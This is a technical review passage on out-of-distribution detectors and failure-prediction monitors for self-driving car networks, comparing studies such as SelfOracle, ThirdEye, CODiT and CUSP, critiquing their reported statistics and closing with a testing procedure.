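The claim that both detectors run in real time holds for deep SVDD but not for every version of the VAE. A new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds, and the VAE takes 75 milliseconds with 20 reconstructions. With ten it takes 37, almost ten times as long as the perception network. The time grows in proportion to the number of reconstructions, so the program seems to make them one after another, and making them in parallel would probably be faster. On a Raspberry Pi, Feng and colleagues' variant of the VAE took about 350 milliseconds for a single reconstruction.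 Storing its numbers at lower precision and adding an accelerator chip increased the time to 492 milliseconds, because the accelerator could not run most of the decoder and had to send intermediate results back to the main processor.

Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, tested the VAE detector on other CARLA drives and got much worse results. They trained and calibrated it on 33 drives in clear daylight. For the test, they took 27 more and added gradually increasing fog, snow or darkness with image-editing software. The detector's AUROC was 0.52 for fog, 0.53 for snow and 0.51 for night, hardly better than chance. Its false alarm rate on normal drives was well below the level the researchers had set, so an engineer could not use that level to predict the actual rate.

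This suggests that good results with one kind of rain, after tuning, are weak evidence of how the detector will perform in other weather. It does not contradict the original rain result, because the weather, the training images and the measure were all different. Kaur and colleagues were also testing the detector as a rival to their own.

CODiT scores windows of 16 frames. A network learns to recognise whether a window is reversed, shuffled or sped up, and its errors on a new window give the score. The AUROC was 0.997 for fog, 0.967 for snow and 0.989 for night. Because the network learns the order of frames, it can also detect a camera stuck on one image, which a detector that scores frames separately would miss if the image looked normal.

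To keep the calibration data independent, Kaur and colleagues take only one window from each calibration drive. With 13 drives, no single p-value can be below 1/14, or about 7%, so they combine 20 p-values from different alterations of the same window and treat them as independent. That assumption is doubtful for the same reason as with several reconstructions. In a test on videos of drifting cars, 14 independent calibration windows gave a false alarm rate far below the chosen level. Using all the overlapping windows, about 860, brought the rate close to that level on average, but overlapping windows lack the independence that the guarantee requires.

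### Alarms for correlated data since 2025

Even with independent frames, reusing one calibration set can cause a false alarm. If the calibration images happen to be slightly easier than normal driving, ordinary frames will keep getting p-values that are a little too low. A gambler who notices this can keep winning until the alarm sounds, although nothing has changed. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) corrects for this by charging the gambler for each bet, so that a bet makes money only if the p-value differs from 0.5 by more than the possible error in the calibration. For 2,040 independent images and 95% confidence, the standard formula gives a possible error of 0.03. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates how each new rank depends on the earlier ones.

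Liu and colleagues also divide the starting money among gamblers who begin betting at different times, so that some have lost nothing when the shift arrives. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples, their method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier martingales. At 20 frames a second, 4,000 samples is 200 seconds of driving, so a detector that reacts slowly after a long normal period would do so on almost every trip.

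Liu and colleagues' guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas the usual guarantee for CUSUM covers only the average time until one. The average time is the more practical target for a car that drives thousands of hours, because a few false alarms over its lifetime are acceptable. Their guarantee also assumes independent scores, so it does not apply directly to successive camera frames.

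Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitor the errors of a network that predicts where other vehicles will go, and allow for dependence between errors over time. In normal traffic, these errors switch between a low and a high level, and the high level can last for several steps, so an ordinary CUSUM may raise a false alarm at a busy junction. Their method compares blocks of 50 errors, taken in successive pairs, with the pattern in normal driving, and adds up the differences in a CUSUM. An earlier paper, *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), gives each driving mode its own threshold.

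Guo and Su show that the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while their upper limit on the detection delay grows only linearly. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms should therefore add about the same amount of delay. On nuScenes, their method had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the best earlier method.

The reported delays are harder to interpret. The comparison sets the average time to a false alarm at about 2 without giving a unit, so readers cannot convert it into false alarms per hour. The average worst-case delay of 17.5 steps is shorter than a block, although the published procedure checks for an alarm only at the end of each block. The method is also limited in a car because a prediction error is known only after the other vehicle has moved.

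Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts its error level after every step to handle changing data. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict collisions of small racing cars. If the true outcome falls outside the predicted range, the next range becomes wider. In the long run, the share of misses approaches the chosen level whatever the data look like. This works because the outcome soon becomes known. An OOD detector gets no such feedback, and if it treated every alarm as a mistake, it would become less sensitive the longer a car drove in fog.

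In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) give the most useful comparison of alarm rules, using an off-road robot. They trained a network to estimate when a human observer would judge it unsafe for the robot to continue, and fed the network's score to five alarm rules. They allowed ten false alarms an hour and set each rule's threshold from the first two minutes of normal driving at each of five sites. One alarm in two minutes is a rate of 30 an hour, so each threshold effectively had to be higher than every value the rule produced in those two minutes.

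| Alarm rule | Dangerous events detected, of 142 | False alarms per hour, lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 85 | 7.3 and 12.9 |
| Threshold on each frame | 53 | 0 and 17.8 |
| Weighted average of recent frames | 37 | 5.7 and 15.9 |
| Sum over a sliding window | 26 | 5.7 and 14.7 |
| Conformal martingale | 16 | 2.4 and 19.6 |

All five rules used the same score, yet the number of detected events ranged from 16 to 85 depending on the rule. The martingale may have done poorly because it shrinks during normal driving, by a factor of about 1.2 per frame on average with the bet that Kang and Seo chose. After ten normal minutes at the robot's two frames a second, it would need more than 140 frames with a p-value of 0.01 to recover, unless the program restarted it. A martingale with restarts might have done much better.

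The CUSUM in this test needed no p-values. It used the score's distance from the median of normal driving, scaled by its usual spread, and subtracted 3 at each frame. The same calculation is easy to add to any of the scores described earlier, including SSD and likelihood regret. But the false alarm rates come from short recordings. The rate of 12.9 an hour at one site was based on two alarms in 9.3 minutes. Even ten false alarms an hour would be far too many for a passenger car, and two minutes of normal driving is too little to set a threshold for a much lower rate.

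## Using alarms in driving tests

An OOD alarm means that an image is unfamiliar, but a test team usually wants to know whether the car is about to fail. The two questions can have different answers:

| | The car fails | The car drives on safely |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar image | Heavy rain at night hides the edge of the road, and the car drives off it | Light snow covers the verge, but the car stays in its lane |
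| Familiar image | In sunshine, a badly trained network drives straight on at a bend | The car completes a sunny lap of a road it trained on |

An input detector should not be expected to catch a failure on a familiar image. Hodge and colleagues describe how such a failure can arise when a team chooses the training settings that give a traffic-sign network the best overall score, but the network fails to learn one sign. If the detector was trained on the same images, it will correctly treat that sign as normal.

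Three studies have judged detectors by how well they predict failures. All three used the Udacity simulator rather than CARLA, and the car only had to stay in its lane on a closed track.

### SelfOracle

Stocco and Calzana trained SelfOracle on images from sunny laps. They tried five networks for reconstructing the images, including a VAE and an autoencoder with one hidden layer. SelfOracle averages the reconstruction error over several frames, so a single odd frame does not set off the alarm.

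The threshold comes from a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, fitted to the errors from normal driving. The tester chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, and the threshold is the error above which that fraction of the fitted distribution lies. For one VAE, the distribution had a mean of 0.038, and the threshold is about 0.056 for a rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%. A fitted curve can also give thresholds for rates too low to measure directly, but these depend on the curve's tail, where there is little data to check the fit.

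The test ran three driving networks on three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations of two laps each. One condition was sunshine, and the others added a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog or a combination, with an intensity that rose and fell over a minute. The researchers divided the drives into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came in a window that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

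| Detector | Chosen false alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in sunshine | False alarms in other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5% | 77.0% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| VAE | 1% | 55.9% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 72.4% | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| Simple autoencoder | 1% | 59.7% | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| DeepRoad's input check | 5% | 32.7% | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| DeepRoad's input check | 1% | 20.9% | 4.0% | 6.3% |

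In their introduction, the researchers give a false alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the threshold that produced the 77% had a false alarm rate of 4.6% in sunshine. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so that is about 55 false alarms an hour. The stricter threshold would give two or three an hour, but it misses almost half of the failures.

The VAE's false alarm rate more than doubled when the conditions changed. Only 405 of its 1,432 alarms in those conditions, or 28%, came before a failure. Many of the others probably detected unfamiliar weather correctly, but the car drove through it without failing.

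SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as it did closer to the failure. The researchers advise caution about this result because the weather on their tracks worsened gradually. An alarm six seconds before a crash may simply mean that it was already raining hard. A fairer test of warning time would include drives with equally heavy rain and no crash.

DeepRoad, a testing tool from 2018, includes a check that compares each image with the training set. It extracts features with VGG19, a network trained to classify photographs, and compresses them to three numbers. The score is the average distance to the nearest training images. Stocco and Calzana wrote their own version because the original code was not available. They found it slow and inaccurate, and used only 3,000 training images to limit the computation. Its poor result is weak evidence against feature distances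 in general, since three numbers can hold very little of what VGG19 extracts.

### Monitoring the driving network itself

An attention map shows how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) computes one for every frame by measuring how much the steering angle would change if each pixel changed slightly, then averaging the result over 20 noisy copies of the image. The map highlights the edges of the lane on a normal drive, but may also highlight the background before a failure.

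One of their two best scores measures how much the map changes between frames, and the other uses a VAE to rebuild the map. The printed formula for the first score subtracts one map from the next without taking absolute values, so increases and decreases would cancel out. The published code is worth checking before reimplementing the method. The alarm goes off if the highest score within a window exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set with a gamma curve as in SelfOracle.

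The test contained 349 failures. About a third happened in bad weather or darkness. The rest came from "mutants", which are driving networks deliberately trained with faults such as wrong labels or a poor learning rate. The mutants drove in sunshine, so the test included failures on familiar images, which SelfOracle's test did not.

ThirdEye predicted 98% of the failures three seconds ahead, and SelfOracle predicted 75%. However, only 44% of ThirdEye's alarms were correct. In one example, a mutant missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose sharply a few seconds before this, while SelfOracle's error crossed the threshold only after the car had left the road.

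SelfOracle still predicted 97% of the mutants' failures one second ahead, 70% two seconds ahead and 54% three seconds ahead. This is probably because a badly steered car drifts into positions that the training images don't show, so the view becomes unfamiliar before the car leaves the road. An input detector can therefore catch some of these failures, but often too late for anyone to act.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tests two ways of estimating a driving network's uncertainty. The first, a deep ensemble, consists of several networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Uncertainty is low when their steering angles are similar. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times, switching off a random set of neurons each time, and measures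 how much the angles vary.

The researchers used the same three kinds of test as ThirdEye, with 265 failures. The moderate tests change only the weather, while the extreme ones also change the light. The table gives precision, then recall, averaged over predictions one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Detector | Extreme conditions | Moderate conditions | Mutants in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 42%, 100% | 91%, 89% | 100%, 92% |
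| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100%, 100% | 91%, 90% | 98%, 93% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 22%, 96% | 26%, 83% | 63%, 95% |
| SelfOracle | 72%, 95% | 44%, 84% | 65%, 57% |
| ThirdEye | 19%, 94% | 12%, 75% | 43%, 95% |

The ensemble of five is the most practical choice. It took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle and 17.7 for the ensemble of 50. ThirdEye took about a hundred times as long as an ensemble. But the researchers' conclusion that ensembles perform best under all conditions is true only of the largest one. In extreme conditions, SelfOracle had much better precision than the ensemble of five and almost the same recall.

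The ranking of SelfOracle and ThirdEye also reversed between studies. On F3, a version of the F1 score that gives recall more weight, ThirdEye led by 85 to 57 in its own paper. SelfOracle led by 75 to 66 in the 2024 study by Grewal and colleagues, who matched the length of each window to the recording's actual frame rate and gave every detector the threshold that worked best for it on the test data. The ranking depends so much on the test procedure that it is a poor basis for choosing between the two.

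The ensembles' success with the mutants also needs careful interpretation, because Grewal and colleagues seem to have run their properly trained networks on existing recordings of the mutants' drives. If so, the ensembles were reacting to the odd positions the faulty networks had steered the car into, not monitoring the faulty networks themselves. An input detector would react in much the same way, but later.

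### Predicting failures in CARLA

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) presents a newer monitor for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, running in CARLA. Its inputs are the outputs of Apollo's modules (the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands) rather than camera images. The monitor learns from simulated drives to predict whether a collision will follow within three seconds. With a false positive rate of 5% per frame, the share of dangerous frames it recognised was 15.2 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier method's in one scenario and 23.8 points higher in the other. It took 6.26 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

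This monitor can catch failures on familiar images, but unlike SelfOracle it needs examples of collisions. To find useful examples, a search program looks for scenarios in which the monitor is wrong and adds them to its training data. On dangerous scenarios that the monitor had previously missed, this method raised F1 by up to 9.7 percentage points more than the best alternative search did. The three-second limit also affects the results, because an alarm 3.5 seconds before a crash counts as false. A false-alarm rate of 5% per frame would be far too high on the road, but it is less of a problem in simulation, where a false alarm only wastes a tester's time.

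Testers can also use alarms to decide where to look for failures that have not happened yet. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, start from CARLA drives without a failure. Their tool, Foresee, finds the moments when another road user came close to the car's path and ranks them by risk. It then restarts the simulation shortly before each of the riskiest moments with a small change, such as replacing the other vehicle with a faster one.

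Foresee exposed 38% more failures than the same kind of search based on SelfOracle's scores, and 129% more than one that chose moments at random. The search based on SelfOracle's scores therefore exposed about 66% more failures than the random one, so image unfamiliarity is useful for choosing where to test, even when the failures are collisions with other traffic. But some of the new collisions may be weak evidence of faults in the driving system, because one of Foresee's changes gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle from anywhere in its range, and no driver could avoid every car that suddenly swerves.

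### Screening generated test images

A detector can also screen images from programs that alter pictures until a network gets them wrong. Dola and colleagues use a VAE whose decoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel. The score is the probability density of the input image under these values, and a low score marks the image as invalid. To set the threshold, they compare images the network was meant to handle with images it was not, such as clothing for a network that reads digits, and choose the value that best separates the two sets.

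They also built the check into a test generator, which searches for images that are both probable under the VAE and misclassified. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. But the same VAE guided the search and decided which tests were valid, so these figures do not show that a person would also judge the tests valid.

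Which images are rejected depends heavily on the model. For one test generator, the VAE rejected between 36% and 46% of the images made for three digit networks and less than 1% of those made for a fourth. PixelCNN++, which computes likelihoods directly, rejected all of them. The researchers had also chosen data sets on which generative models don't assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, and an engineer working with road images can't count on that.

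In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared the results of Dola and colleagues' check and SelfOracle with the judgements of 220 people. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the labels the network is meant to use. Five test generators produced images of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday things. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella left out those on which the two disagreed.

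They report that the automatic checks matched human judgement 78% of the time and call this a good match. But people accepted 819 of the 914 remaining pictures, so a check that accepted everything would have matched them about 90% of the time. Adding up the published counts gives a clearer picture:

| Check | Valid images wrongly rejected, of 819 | Invalid images caught, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Dola and colleagues' VAE | 216 | 40 |
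| SelfOracle | 107 | 29 |

Both checks rejected more valid images than invalid ones. The worst results came from digits whose black background a generator had partly lightened. Dola and colleagues' check rejected 65 of the 75 such digits that people could read and accepted all 18 that people could not. On the photographs, both checks accepted every image, including incoherent patches of texture. Riccio and Tonella explain that the VAEs had learned so many small details from the varied training images that they could rebuild almost anything.

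Validity checks also miss images whose correct label has changed. On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images kept their original label. If a generator turns a 5 into a clear 1 and the network classifies it as a 1, the test wrongly records a failure. The bent roads in Baresi and colleagues' generated images cause the same problem.

None of these tests used driving images, but they show why screening is risky for a driving team. Dola and colleagues count an image as valid if it resembles the training data, while Riccio and Tonella count it as valid if a person can recognise it. An image of an overturned truck or a snow-covered street is valid only by the second definition. A filter strict enough to remove nonsense may therefore remove these images too, leaving tests that are easy for the network.

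*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, a 2023 overview, describes a framework that assesses an image's features with a generative model and, separately, its pixels with measures of visual quality. A driving team could use the visual quality measures to reject broken images and the generative model's score only to sort the rest.

Dola and colleagues also suggest a design in which an OOD detector checks the network's input and the program returns an error if the input is unfamiliar. Testers would use familiar images for the network and a wider range for the detector. In a car, the error would be an alarm. Given an image of a snowy street, the car would pass the test if the network handled it correctly or the alarm sounded, so testers would not have to discard the image.

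### A procedure for a test team

1. Before the first drive, decide what counts as a failure, how early an alarm must come, and how many false alarms are acceptable. Hodge and colleagues recommend measurable targets, such as a stated false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, over a general demand for a "robust" detector.
2. For every frame, log the score, the alarm state, the perception network's error and the driving network's output. Also log the weather settings, the random seed, and the position, heading, speed and model of every road user, so that the team can restart a drive from any moment.
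3. Merge alarms that are close together into one event, and sort the events by whether a failure followed.
4. Inspect first the alarms where the car came close to failing. Rerun those moments with small changes, as Foresee does, to see whether a failure appears.
5. Next, inspect alarms with a large perception error but no close call. The same error could cause a crash in heavier traffic.
6. Check a random sample of the remaining alarms, including some from normal drives. If most of them come from the same kind of harmless scene, such as a row of trees, add more such scenes to the detector's training data or adjust the threshold.

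The team should also examine every failure without a timely alarm, since it can't find these failures from the alarm log alone. *MoDitector* (2025) describes a way to find the cause in CARLA by rerunning the failed scenario and replacing one module's output with the correct answer from the simulator, starting at that module's first error. In the paper's tests, correct perception prevented 89.2% of the failures that the researchers had attributed to perception. If correcting perception prevents the failure and the images were familiar, a lower alarm threshold is unlikely to help, and the team should fix the perception network or monitor it directly. If the failure remains, another module may be responsible.

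A driving test report should separate late alarms from missing ones, and failures in familiar conditions from those in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a car fails 40 times, 32 of them in unfamiliar conditions. The alarm comes in time for 22 of those 32, too late for 6 and not at all for 4. It also misses all 8 failures in familiar conditions. The detector gives a timely warning of 69% of the failures in unfamiliar conditions, which are the ones it could reasonably catch, but only 55% of all failures. The first figure is useful for comparing detectors, and the second for deciding whether the car needs another monitor.

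The report should give the number of separate failures next to each percentage. Even a detector that misses none of 30 independent failures could have a true miss rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence.
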